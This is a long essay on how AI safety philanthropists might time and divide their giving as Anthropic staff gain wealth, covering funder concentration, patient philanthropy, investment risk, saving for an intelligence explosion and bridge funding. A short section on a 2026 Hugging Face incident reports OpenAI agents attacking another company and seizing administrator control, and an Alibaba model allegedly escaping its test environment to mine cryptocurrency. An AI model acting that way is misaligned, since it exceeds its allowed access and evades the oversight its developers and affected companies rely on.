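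Even if the critics are right about the bias, pause campaigns aren't necessarily urgent, because an early donor who has kept some money can still fund them in 2028 if Anthropic's staff refuse to. But staying independent gets harder with time, because a group that has tripled its staff with money from AI company employees can't easily turn down the next gift. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and in March the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. An early donor could offer a three-year grant to a group that tests or criticises AI companies, on condition that it adopts such a policy before May.

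This only works if someone else replaces the money the group turns down, and ordinary members might. Environmental groups grew very quickly in the 1960s and 1970s with support from ordinary members, even though such groups often obstruct business. A pause movement could grow the same way, especially after AI's prominence in the November elections. A donor could help by paying for membership drives, which would leave the group less dependent on any rich person's opinion.

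### One large funder or several

Before Anthropic went public, the field's agenda depended heavily on one funder. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic AI safety funding. Many groups got about 80% of their budget from it. It had also recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including work at many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Each decision may have been sensible, but a topic can lose most of its budget when a funder of that size leaves.

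Coefficient Giving agrees that this is a weakness. It has asked other funders to correct its blind spots and says it has sometimes wished others had made different bets. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* argues that people who think independently in separate organisations hedge better than the same people in one office, and that one dominant funder is also a single point of failure.

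A simple calculation supports the point about hedging. Suppose a funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects. If two funders judge independently, both reject only 16% of them. If they rely on the same adviser, the figure stays at 40%. But independence also lets more harmful projects through. If each funder wrongly accepts 10% of harmful projects, 19% will get funding from at least one of the two. Two independent funders are clearly better for ordinary research, where a bad grant mostly wastes money. They may not be better for political campaigns that could turn a party against AI safety.

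The new wealth could reduce this concentration or increase it. If hundreds of new donors chose their own grants, they would be the most varied set of funders the field has had. But they have demanding jobs, and Coefficient Giving already invites people who give over $250,000 a year to put money into its funds. If most of the new donors accept, Coefficient Giving would have even more influence over the agenda. An early donor who wants variety could fund advisers with different views of the danger now, since the new donors will probably decide in 2027 whom to listen to.

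### When the early agenda is wrong

FLI's reviewers chose their topics in 2015, before anyone had built a modern chatbot. If the field had kept to those topics, it would have spent years preparing for a different kind of AI. FLI partly avoided this by holding back about $4 million for whichever areas looked most promising later.

Funding an agenda can also have effects that nobody planned. The judges who took Manne's course sent more people to prison, even though criminal law wasn't a focus of the course. In bioethics, early laws and court decisions still have an outsized influence, and people still debate whether the change was good.

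Donors can correct a bad agenda, as they did in the conservative legal movement. The movement's first public-interest law firms depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their principles when these conflicted with profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz harshly criticized these failings in a report for the Scaife Foundation, arguing that the movement should rely less on business and compete over ideas at universities. Many conservative foundations changed course, and firms that opened in 1989 and 1991 did much better at the Supreme Court. But the correction took about a decade, and AI safety may not have that long.

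Suppose an early donor has $1 million, and only one of two rival research agendas will turn out to be useful. The donor thinks there's a 60% chance that it's agenda A. In 2028, later donors will spend $20 million on one agenda that still has researchers. Giving either agenda $500,000 now is enough to keep researchers working on it until then. The table shows the expected total funding for the useful agenda.

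| What the early donor does | How later donors choose | Useful spending |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into A | They can only fund A | $12.6 million |
| Splits the money | They pick the useful agenda 80% of the time | $16.5 million |
| Splits the money | They pick it 60% of the time | $12.5 million |
| Splits the money | They pick it 40% of the time | $8.5 million |

Splitting the money is much better if later donors learn something by 2028 and act on it. If they know no more than the early donor knows now, splitting makes almost no difference. If ties to a company make them choose badly, the early donor does better by leaving them only one option. This result is uncomfortable for critics of Anthropic, who must rely more on their own judgement the less they trust that of its staff.

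An early donor can often pay for the same kind of work in a way that leaves later donors either more or less choice:

| Early grant | More choice later | Less choice later |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI models | Rival groups build several tests and publish the flaws in each | One score becomes the pass mark for every grant |
| University posts | The researcher may pursue any approach to safety | The post is only for one method |
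| Advice for new donors | Advisers who disagree publish their reasons | One adviser circulates a single list |
| Research programmes | Some money stays unallocated until the first results | All of it goes to topics chosen at the start |

Funding several approaches gives later donors more choice, but five approaches with two researchers each may all be too small to produce anything. If the decisive period comes in 2027, later donors will have little time to learn, and concentrating on the approach that looks best now makes more sense. If it is three or more years away, a donor could start with a less expensive version of what Horowitz did, by paying a few informed critics to say which parts of AI safety aren't working and publishing their report before May, when most of Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

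## What could current funders gain by holding money back?

Early donors can also keep their options open by waiting. By 2028 their money might have grown, they will know more, and they may be able to buy work from AI systems much stronger than today's. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has estimated that a large donor might want to give only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (August 2026) reports that estimate and argues for 30–50% instead. Both sides take very fast AI progress seriously, so they differ mainly over what money will be able to do once that progress happens.

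### Patience over centuries

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known general case for waiting, known as *patient philanthropy*. At a 5% return, $1,000 becomes about $17 million in 200 years, according to *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). Most people care little about the distant future, so a donor who does care can buy influence over it cheaply. Trammell gives the example of land, where a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying outright, so ownership from year 100 onwards effectively costs about 10% of the purchase price.

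He also argues that later donors know more. Nobody 200 years ago could have paid for bed nets against malaria, because the nets didn't exist and nobody knew about germs. His other reason is that the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good, so a better time to give probably lies ahead.

While a patient donor waits, impatient donors will pay for today's needs. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) therefore treats the best time to give as depending partly on other funders, since one donor's schedule affects what the rest spend. He has guessed that if a patient donor and an ordinary, impatient donor of equal wealth share a narrow cause, the patient one should start spending after about fifty years.

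The argument for waiting fails if the money is too likely to become useless. At a 5% return, waiting lowers the fund's expected value if the chance that war, bad trustees or human extinction makes it worthless is more than about 1 in 21 each year. The argument can also fail if doing good becomes more expensive as the world gets richer.

Trammell's argument also relies on other donors spending their money, which leaves the patient donor with a large share of total funding. In AI safety, the richest prospective donors have hardly begun to give, so an early donor's share will probably shrink over the next two years however patiently they invest. Trammell's point about a pivotal moment fits AI better, but that moment may be only a few years away, leaving little time for investments to compound.

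### Can investments keep up with the new wealth?

Kaufman's ninefold hurdle was for a single charity. If the whole field's funding triples, money held back has to triple under logarithmic returns to do as much good as it would if spent now, or grow by about half on the flatter curve. The table shows how long that growth takes if the field's funding triples once and then stays level.

| Annual return | Years to break even, logarithmic returns | Years to break even, flatter returns |
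|---|---|---|
| 7%, roughly the US stock market's average over a century | 16 | 6 |
| 20% | 6 | 2.3 |
| 65% | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The last row is based on Zach Stein-Perlman's March 2026 report that his AI-focused portfolio had returned about 65% a year, before tax, for five years. That rate multiplies money by about twelve over five years. A funder who could sustain it would break even by early 2029 on the less favourable curve and gain after that. But those were very good years for AI stocks in general, and one investor's record is weak evidence about the next two years.

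MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson expect even more. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect their investments to multiply by perhaps 10 to 100, and that the market hasn't priced this in. If AI could do most paid work, the owners of chips and AI companies might well collect a much larger share of the world's income. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026).

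One reader of Manifund's reply suggested that if such returns were easy to get, everyone able to save this way should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026).

Part of that loss came from Jane Street's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set up to bet on AI. The fund had borrowed money to make larger bets. When AI stocks fell in July, its banks demanded more cash or security for their loans (*margin calls*). The fund sold about $16 billion of shares to the investment firm Citadel in less than a day, according to 李 in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*.

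The same report says that the fund gained 439% in the first half of the year. It then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). A donor who invested in January would have nearly doubled their money by the end of September, while one who invested at the start of July would need a gain of about 186% to recover their loss.

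Those figures don't include the autumn. Chip stocks fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). Anthropic's shares traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November before they recovered. Donors can ignore swings like these if they plan to give in ten years, but not if they have promised to pay salaries in 2027.

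### When the other donors are rich too

Stein-Perlman argues that most of the Anthropic stock that will ever go to this kind of philanthropy should be sold as soon as possible and reinvested. His first reason is that other investments can earn more, mostly by using borrowed money. His second is that future donors already hold so much Anthropic stock that if the company does well, they will all be rich and an extra dollar will do less good. He thinks the first reason is about five times as important, though some of his collaborators dispute that.

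The argument from borrowing looks weaker after July. The usual way to borrow is the way Situational Awareness did it, and a fund that has to sell at the bottom misses the recovery. Situational Awareness also offered little diversification away from Anthropic, whose stock made up about $5 billion of the fund's assets of about $10 billion after the sale.

The argument about other donors' wealth applies to AI stocks in general. For example, there might be two equally likely futures. In a boom, AI stocks triple and AI safety funding grows sixfold. In a slump, AI stocks halve and the field's funding stays the same. In this example, AI stocks have an expected return of 75%, while cash earns nothing. The table shows how much good a dollar does on average, compared with giving it now.

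| | Logarithmic returns | Flatter returns |
|---|---|---|
| Give now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hold cash | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Hold AI stocks | 0.50 | 1.01 |

Under logarithmic returns, AI stocks do less good than cash despite their 75% return, because the profits come when other funders are also rich. On the flatter curve, AI stocks do about as much good as giving now. So investment alone justifies waiting only if returns are very high and the value of money declines gently.

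Manifund's own example is more extreme. A donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding, or could wait for the money to grow tenfold. By then, other people's AI money would have grown tenfold too, from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1% of a year's giving. The $100 billion is well above Berger's $40 billion estimate and covers every cause, so the example exaggerates the effect on AI safety. But Manifund is right that buying AI stocks wouldn't put a current funder ahead of the new donors, who already own them.

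Investing in AI also gives a donor conflicting political interests. On 5 November the main index of chip stocks fell by as much as 11.2%, partly because investors worried that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). A donor who funds AI regulation and owns chip stocks is in a sense hedged, since the portfolio does best when the regulation fails. But they also have a reason to hope for an AI boom and play down its risks. Stein-Perlman thinks betting on big AI companies has a negligible effect on the speed of AI progress, which seems right for most individual donors.

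### What will be clearer by late 2027?

A donor who waits a year will see the answers to some questions that matter for grants now.

| Question | When it should be clearer | Present choice it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Has Congress passed an AI law, and does it override state laws? | During 2027 | Whether to fund state campaigns, or work on audits and enforcement |
| Is AI progress still speeding up? | By mid-2027 | How long a project can take to produce anything |
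| Can AI agents find and fix dangers that nobody has built a test for? | Perhaps late 2027 | Whether to pay for fellowships or for computing |
| Do fellowships add researchers to the field? | 2027, if somebody pays for a study with a comparison group | Whether to expand them |
| What do Anthropic's staff fund? | Summer and autumn 2027 | Which groups will still be short of money |

Some information isn't worth waiting for. A donor who waits to see whether Congress passes a law can't then help write it, and new information is no use to a donor who would fund the same group whatever they learned.

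Waiting to learn more is worthwhile only if the knowledge makes up for the fall in how much good each dollar does. Suppose one of two research methods does three times as much good as the other, but nobody yet knows which. Knowing the answer would let a donor do 1.5 times as much good as picking at random. If the field's funding has tripled by the time the answer is clear, that gain is too small to justify waiting under logarithmic returns and roughly breaks even on the flatter curve.

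Waiting does much better when most options are worthless. If only one proposal in ten is good, a donor who picks a good one half the time does five times as well as one who picks at random. This more than makes up for a tripling of funding on either curve. Early research agendas may well be like this, and political campaigns possibly are too.

But the donor has to be able to learn which proposal was the good one. Stein-Perlman, who evaluates grants, says judging a past grant is often no easier than judging a new application. And if every donor waits for evidence about a method, nobody will pay for the first trial, and in late 2027 donors will know about as much as they do now. Manifund similarly says that donors get better at giving by doing it and looking back at what worked.

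Another drawback of public evidence for an early donor is that richer donors can read it too. If a study in September 2027 shows that one method works, Anthropic's staff could fund it the same month. The last row of the table is an exception, because once the staff have made their first large grants, an early donor can see which good groups they passed over, and nobody else's money has filled those gaps. This is probably the best reason to keep some money until autumn 2027, especially for groups that the new donors might avoid.

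### Money for the period of fastest progress

The most ambitious reason to wait is the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, a hypothetical period when AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. MacAskill and Davidson think donors should do most of their spending during this period, not before it. Today, a donor with $50 million for research has to find a hundred or more good people, which can take years. If AI systems could fully replace human researchers, the donor could buy as much AI labour as the money allowed, without having to recruit people.

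AI labour is already cheap for tasks it can do, as with the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, and a dollar in 2028 may buy far better work. MacAskill and Davidson suggest using such labour for pandemic defences, computer security and the study of what happens inside AI models, as well as neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. They expect donors who adapt faster than large institutions to find bargains.

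Tristan Cook's model provides another argument for holding money back. In it, funders can keep some capital until a "fire alarm" for advanced AI and then spend all of it, and safety research can get better returns after the alarm than before. Cook says he hasn't recomputed the results since Trammell found a subtle problem in how this part of the model was implemented.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers", according to a comment under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argued that by the time the savings pay off, people will either be dead or have lost control, or they will be winning and money will be plentiful. One reply is that MacAskill thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money could still matter a great deal after the danger of extinction has passed. That reply doesn't work for donors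 who care mainly about preventing catastrophe.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, reached a conclusion similar to Mowshowitz's from a milder premise. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said that if AI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need philanthropy, which makes the case for spending now much stronger.

A more practical objection is that a reserve is useful only if a donor can turn it into work quickly. If the fastest period lasts twelve months and it takes nine to hire staff, sign contracts and get access to the right models, three months are left for the work. A donor who had arranged all of that beforehand might get eleven. Computing power could also be hard to buy then, since AI companies would want the same chips and could pay more.

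Cheap AI labour doesn't remove every delay either. In *Will parallelization limits delay an intelligence explosion?*, a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well people can divide, coordinate and recombine the researchers' work. MacAskill himself worries that good large-scale philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that have to come one after another, however much thinking a donor can buy. Manifund adds that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems to solve alignment looks a lot like letting AI take over.

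### The Hugging Face incident

An episode from July 2026 suggests that money can't buy a good relationship with an AI company at short notice. AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's computing systems. OpenAI then published a fairly detailed account and let outsiders investigate. A post that Stein-Perlman shared for a friend gives much of the credit to some good people at OpenAI, and to METR and Redwood, which had kept up a good relationship with the company. By contrast, when a model at the Chinese company Alibaba allegedly broke out of its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency, the public got a few sentences in a research paper and a tweet.

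Even the OpenAI inquiry had severe limits. A critic on the same forum complained that the investigators could examine only one week of activity, could answer only seven set questions, and had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. The AI models they used to read the records included one that had done some of the damage. An extra $10 million that week probably wouldn't have removed these limits, but hiring two more investigators a year earlier, or a lawyer to negotiate access in advance, might have.

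MacAskill seems to agree with part of this. He thinks the best ways to spend money now will often be those that let a donor give more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. For an early donor, that could mean keeping a small incident team on staff, agreeing access terms with several AI companies, or paying a group to practise supervising large numbers of AI agents. Manifund thinks ordinary grants to young organisations have much the same effect, which makes it harder to distinguish saving for the intelligence explosion from simply giving.

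Cash for emergencies is most valuable before the lockups end. If something like the Hugging Face incident happens in March 2027, most of Anthropic's staff will still be unable to sell their shares, and few donors apart from Coefficient Giving and a handful of fast funders will be able to send $200,000 within two days. By 2028, hundreds of people may be able to do so. An emergency reserve therefore probably shouldn't be held for many years. It also shouldn't be in AI stocks, because an alarming incident could make them fall just when the donor needs to sell.

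### Which donors should wait?

Very large donors have the most reason to hold money back. MacAskill estimates that the opportunities worth funding now total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Someone with $10 billion could fund all of them and still have most of the fortune left, and spending it faster might attract grifters or distort the field. According to Forethought's summary of the podcast, the case is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $100,000 will not run out of good opportunities, so a shortage of them is no reason to save.

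Waiting can also be reasonable for a donor who wants to fund work that AI company employees avoid and who thinks the decisive period is ten years away. That work's budget may not grow much when the new wealth arrives, so a 20% return would pay for 20% more of it. The donor still has to watch for groups that would close in the meantime, as the Center for AI Policy did.

Funders who wait may no longer want to give when the time comes. MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably transferring the money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution. That is too elaborate for most people, but they could write down now what they will fund and by what date.

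Small donors with short timelines have little reason to wait, and the same is true of donors whose favourite groups are popular at Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff have the weakest case for saving. An employee might have $1 million in cash from the February share sale and $20 million in locked shares, and plan to give most of it away. Their later donations will reduce the good that each dollar does, and they already have a far larger bet on AI than any adviser would recommend. If they give the $1 million this winter, they will still have about 95% of their money to invest, to give once they have learned more, or to keep for an emergency.

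## Should current funders concentrate on urgent gifts and leave the rest to later donors?

A donor who decides to give this winter still has to choose what to pay for. An appealing answer is to divide the work by date. Early donors would fund whatever can't wait, and the people who sell AI company shares in 2027 and 2028 would fund everything else. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. Some gifts lose most of their value within about a year.
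2. Later donors will fund the other good work.
3. Donors can tell which gifts are urgent.
4. The groups that do the other work will still exist when the new wealth arrives.

### The urgent list is short

Some gifts clearly lose most of their value in a year, such as money for a campaign in the 2027 Texas legislature. But many gifts that people call urgent lose less. Funding for work on the text of a federal AI law loses perhaps 30% to 60% of its value if it arrives in August, and on a ten-year timeline, a nine-month delay reduces the value of a beginner's research training by about 9%. Someone who expects the decisive period in 2028 will consider many more gifts urgent than someone who expects it in 2038, so two people could accept the same argument and fund quite different things.

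Gifts that can't wait also tend to be small. At a guess, a few lawyers, a special election and a year's pay for some people changing jobs might cost tens of millions of dollars this winter, while the field commits over $1 billion a year. The field as a whole therefore has to spend most of its money on something else, even though a donor with $100,000 can give all of it to urgent work.

### Later donors may be slow or prefer other causes

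The Anthropic founders can legally change their minds about their pledges. Money that staff have put into a donor-advised fund (DAF) can't go back to them, but it can sit there for years or go to another cause.

The Giving Pledge is the obvious precedent. Since 2010, roughly 200 of the wealthiest Americans have made a non-binding promise to give away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or at death. *Slow Philanthropy*, an essay by Bradach for the philanthropy adviser Bridgespan, cites research by the Institute for Policy Studies finding that fewer than half of the signatories who have died gave away that much, and that Laura and John Arnold were the only living signatories who had. These counts may be too harsh, because little of what people leave in their wills is public and most signatories still have time to give. But a few have revised their pledges or dropped them.

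Bradach also reports that American households with at least $500 million give away a steady 1.2% of their assets a year. If Anthropic's founders did the same, they would give $1.7 billion a year from stakes worth about $140 billion at the offer price. If half of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $840 million a year, raising its present funding by roughly half. So even slow givers could pay for a good deal of ordinary work, provided they care about AI safety and start soon.

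Estimates such as Berger's $40 billion a year assume that donors will spend a tenth of their assets annually. Geneva Global quotes an observation that MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney are virtually the only major billionaires who have ever done that consistently. Two advisers to tech donors, writing in Fortune (2026), blame much of the gap between donors' intentions and their actual giving on the infrastructure for giving away large sums. If they're right, better advice could help Anthropic's donors give faster, though advisers have an interest in that conclusion.

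Promised money can also vanish altogether, as the FTX Future Fund's did in 2022.

Advocates for other causes are also seeking the new wealth. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the animal welfare grantmaker Lewis Bollard had discussed factory farming with employees at informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI. Patel had offered to match $250,000 of donations through FarmKind, a fundraising group, and other donors claimed the whole match in less than two days. The campaign eventually raised $2.3 million. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, makes the case for global health in its article series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), with proposals on vaccination and the care of mothers and newborns. These are good causes, and the people working on them have far more experience of spending large sums than people in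 AI safety do. Some of Anthropic's staff will reasonably prefer them.

### Two forecasts of the money

Manifold's *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money* (2026) is a forecasting question on which people bet play money. It asks how much charities will have received from Anthropic shares and the company's matching programme by the end of 2030. Before the company listed, the odds were:

| Donated by the end of 2030 | Chance |
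|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Under $100 million | 12% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 14% |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | 16% |
| $3 billion to $10 billion | 23% |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | 16% |
| Over $30 billion | 13% |

The median is just over $3 billion. Spread over 2027 to 2030, that would be about $800 million a year across all causes, much less than Coefficient Giving already gives.

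The forecast is probably too low. Only about a dozen people had traded, and the commenters were discussing a $380 billion company, about a quarter of Anthropic's value at its listing. The question also excludes money that stays in a donor-advised fund or foundation and any gift that the question's author can't verify. One commenter on Manifold guessed that charities would receive $5 billion but that the author could count only $500 million. Another warned people not to base any decision on the forecast. Even so, the traders gave a 32% chance to less than $1 billion, which is a reason to doubt that the money is certain to arrive.

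The scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) gives very different results. In its base case, funding for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level until 2035. The field can use only $920 million of the 2028 funding well, because it has too few people and organisations. About $20 billion is unspent by the end of 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033.

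Chuzeville presents the model as a scenario, not a forecast. Its yearly total includes only the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation. The model has the foundation giving about $3.2 billion of that total, but the foundation gave only about $41 million to all causes in 2025, though it has become more active since. The estimate of how much money the field can use also looks low, because Coefficient Giving alone is committing more than that this year, though partly in multi-year grants.

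In Chuzeville's base case, the founders give about $3.7 billion a year to AI safety. That is more than four times what the Manifold median implies for all Anthropic donors' giving to all causes. Neither source gives a reliable probability that later donors will fund ordinary AI safety work. But even in Chuzeville's more optimistic model, little new money arrives in 2027, so someone else would have to pay for the ordinary work until 2028.

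### How much better must ordinary work be?

The earlier formula for the gain from funding shows how much this uncertainty matters. For ordinary work that later donors like, which loses 5% of its value by waiting, the gain was about 0.24. That figure assumed that the new wealth comes, that the replacement probability is 0.9, and that the next-best option is worth only 0.1.

If the new wealth doesn't come, the replacement probability might fall to 0.2. The field would still be short of money, so a later donor could put any money the early gift freed to better use, worth perhaps 0.6. The gain from the early gift would then be 1 − 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.6) = 0.93, nearly as much as from an urgent gift worth 1.

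Now suppose there's a 70% chance that the money comes, and that the ordinary work does *k* times as much good today as the urgent gift. The later donor's other options don't change, so the gain from funding the ordinary work is 0.145*k* + 0.09 if the money comes and 0.81*k* + 0.12 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 70% and 30% gives 0.3445*k* + 0.099. This equals 1, the value of the urgent gift, when *k* is about 2.6, so the ordinary work has to do about 2.6 times as much good today to be as good a choice.

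The table gives this hurdle for other probabilities. The last column uses a milder assumption, that the new wealth only triples the field's funding and a later donor's next-best option is still worth a third.

| Chance that the money comes | Hurdle if funding grows tenfold | Hurdle if funding triples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Urgency therefore usually multiplies a gift's value by something like 1.5 to 4, which isn't enough on its own to decide which gifts to make. An excellent research group can easily be three times as good as a mediocre campaign with a real deadline, and a donor who made only urgent gifts would pass over the research group.

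Mistakes about urgency lower the hurdle further. Suppose half of the gifts that look urgent are ordinary work that later donors like, and look urgent only because a fundraiser set a deadline. If there is a 70% chance that the money comes, the average urgent-looking gift is then worth about 0.72, and ordinary work has to be only about 1.8 times as valuable to match it.

It is unclear whether donors do better than that. Some of what they need to know is easy to look up, such as the last day for filing a bill in Texas. But they also have to judge whether a group can achieve anything by that day and whether somebody else would pay later. Even GiveWell described its estimates of how likely other malaria funders were to step in as subjective guesses.

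The formula may also overstate the value of ordinary gifts, because it credits the early donor with whatever a displaced funder does with the money it saves. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* (to *funge* is to displace another donor's money) considers the case where the funder never spends those savings. It discusses small gifts to GiveWell's recommended charities, which might save Open Philanthropy money that would still be unspent when human-level AI arrived. If the same happened to the new AI safety donors, their next-best option would be worth nothing, and the gain on popular work would fall from 0.24 to about 0.15.

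### The two-to-five-times estimate

Some ordinary work may clear the hurdle of 2.6. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organisation can typically point outside donors to AI safety opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal dollar of its main funder, Good Ventures.

This estimate has almost nothing to do with deadlines. Good Ventures turns down some projects that its own advisers consider outstanding, and a few conservative policy groups are a poor fit for it. Advocates also gain credibility from donors who suit their politics and location, such as visibly right-leaning donors for a right-leaning group or European donors for a group that works on EU law. Coefficient Giving adds that AI safety is underfunded, with climate philanthropy about 20 times as large. That is a reason to give to AI safety, but it can't explain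 the multiple, because it raises the value of Good Ventures' dollars too.

Most of Anthropic's staff are no better placed than Moskovitz to lend credibility to a conservative think tank. Such work may therefore stay short of money after the lockup ends. Ordinary work that later donors avoid has to be only about 9% better than an urgent gift to justify funding it instead. On that estimate, a Republican businesswoman with $500,000 could do more good by funding a sound right-leaning AI policy group than by looking for urgent gifts.

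There are some reasons to doubt the estimate, though. Coefficient Giving published it in October 2025 while asking donors to work with the organisation, and gave no calculation. The organisation's AI safety commitments have roughly tripled since then, so it may have filled some of the gaps itself. The best of these opportunities are also limited, so the multiple is probably smaller for a donor with $50 million. Some of the opportunities behind the estimate could also be urgent, and those would be better than both kinds of gift in the example.

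### Bridge funding

Current funders who leave ordinary work to later donors also need somebody to keep the organisations open until then. *Bridge funding* supports a sound organisation from the end of its current funding to the start of the next. It pays for ordinary work, but it becomes urgent if the organisation would otherwise cut staff.

Suppose a group spends $2 million a year and runs out of money at the end of March 2027, and that new donors could take over in October. If nobody funds the group in between, the staff leave, and a donor who arrives in October needs nine months to rebuild the team. The work then restarts in July 2028, after a 15-month break. An early donor could prevent the whole break by giving $1 million, which covers only six months of the group's spending.

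If there is a 70% chance that a later donor turns up, the bridge saves 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 12.3 months of work on average, about twice what $1 million normally buys from this group. This assumes the later donor would spend about as much while the team rebuilt as when it worked normally. The numbers are invented, but the advantage is plausible wherever a team takes a long time to assemble.

A group is also in danger before it runs out of money. A responsible board starts making cuts while it can still pay people what it owes them, and good engineers may take a job at an AI company as soon as they hear about the shortage. A group with money until June might therefore need a funding commitment in February.

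The main risk of bridge funding is that no later donor turns up. A donor can limit the damage by asking whether six more months of the group's work would be worth the price even if no new money were coming. If so, the grant will have been worth making even if nobody takes over the funding. If the group is worth saving only because Anthropic's staff might want to fund it, the donor is betting on the preferences of people who have hardly begun to give.

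A group that asks for bridge funding until October should also be able to name several funders who might take over then, preferably including some whose money doesn't come from AI. Geneva Global warns charities that they could spend more than 18 months pursuing one unlikely AI donor while neglecting all others. It also points to the aid groups that lost their main source of money when the US aid agency USAID suddenly collapsed in 2025.

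Sometimes a guarantee can replace an immediate gift. If a group has reserves but plans to cut staff as a precaution, an early donor could promise it $1 million in October, payable only if no other donor has provided the money by then. If there is a 70% chance that another donor will, the promise costs $300,000 on average. The early donor still has to keep the full $1 million available and protected from a fall in AI stocks.

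Most of the field's larger groups don't need urgent gifts, since Redwood, Epoch AI and others have multi-year grants. The groups at risk are more likely to be small, or to do work that makes the big funders uncomfortable.

### When donors wait for each other

A plan to leave work to later donors depends on what those donors expect. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. Each has a fixed budget and decides when to spend it. In the simplest versions, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later, even if the difference in patience is small.

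The impatient funder has an advantage in this model. It can spend faster than it would alone because it knows that the patient funder will fund the later years. The patient funder would prefer it to slow down, but has no good way to make it do so. It could threaten to leave the later years unfunded, but carrying out that threat would hurt a cause that both of them care about.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. A donor who expects the decisive period to come in 2028 behaves like an impatient funder, since money that arrives afterwards is worth little to them. They can spend everything on this winter's deadlines and let people with longer timelines pay for training and research in 2029. This might be a sensible division of labour, but an early donor who relies on Anthropic's staff to fund the later work has much less security than the impatient funder in Trammell's model. In the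 model, everyone eventually spends their whole budget on the shared cause, whereas Anthropic's staff can give to other causes, such as malaria nets, or spend the money on themselves.

A different problem can arise between donors with similar timelines, because each would rather the other paid. GiveWell described this "giver's dilemma" in 2014, and one of its own cases shows how a donor can lose influence by being honest. GiveWell thought that SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms, could use up to $6.3 million that year. A donor who planned to give it $1 million thought it should get as much as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the planned gift into account, it would have asked its other donors for $1 million less, and SCI would still have received $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million,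 halfway between the two, so that the donor's honesty wouldn't cancel the gift's whole effect.

GiveWell also arranged for Good Ventures to announce its grants before the December giving season. If Good Ventures had waited and topped up every charity to its target, other donors' choices between those charities would not have changed how much each one received, and those donors would have had a reason to wait too.

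Before May, Coefficient Giving could publish how much of each large grantee's 2028 budget it expects to cover. Anthropic's staff could then see which budget gaps would remain. Without that information, the staff may assume that Coefficient Giving will always pay for well-known groups, while Coefficient Giving assumes that the staff soon will, leaving the groups waiting for money from both.

### Trading donations across the lockup

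Stein-Perlman has suggested another way for donors to cooperate. A donor with cash now could let Anthropic staff choose where it goes, and in return the staff could later let that donor direct some of their donations. The agreement would be explicit but not legally enforceable.

An early donor and a later donor could both benefit from funding each other's priorities. Suppose an Anthropic engineer knows of an urgent policy project but can't sell shares until May. An early donor cares more about a campaign that most of the engineer's colleagues avoid, and the campaign can wait until 2028. The early donor gives the policy project $100,000 now, and the engineer funds the campaign later.

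They would have to agree on a price. If the field's funding triples and returns are logarithmic, a dollar today does as much good as three dollars after the new wealth arrives, so a fair return would be about $300,000. If the early donor thinks there's only a 70% chance that the engineer will keep the promise, the price rises to about $430,000.

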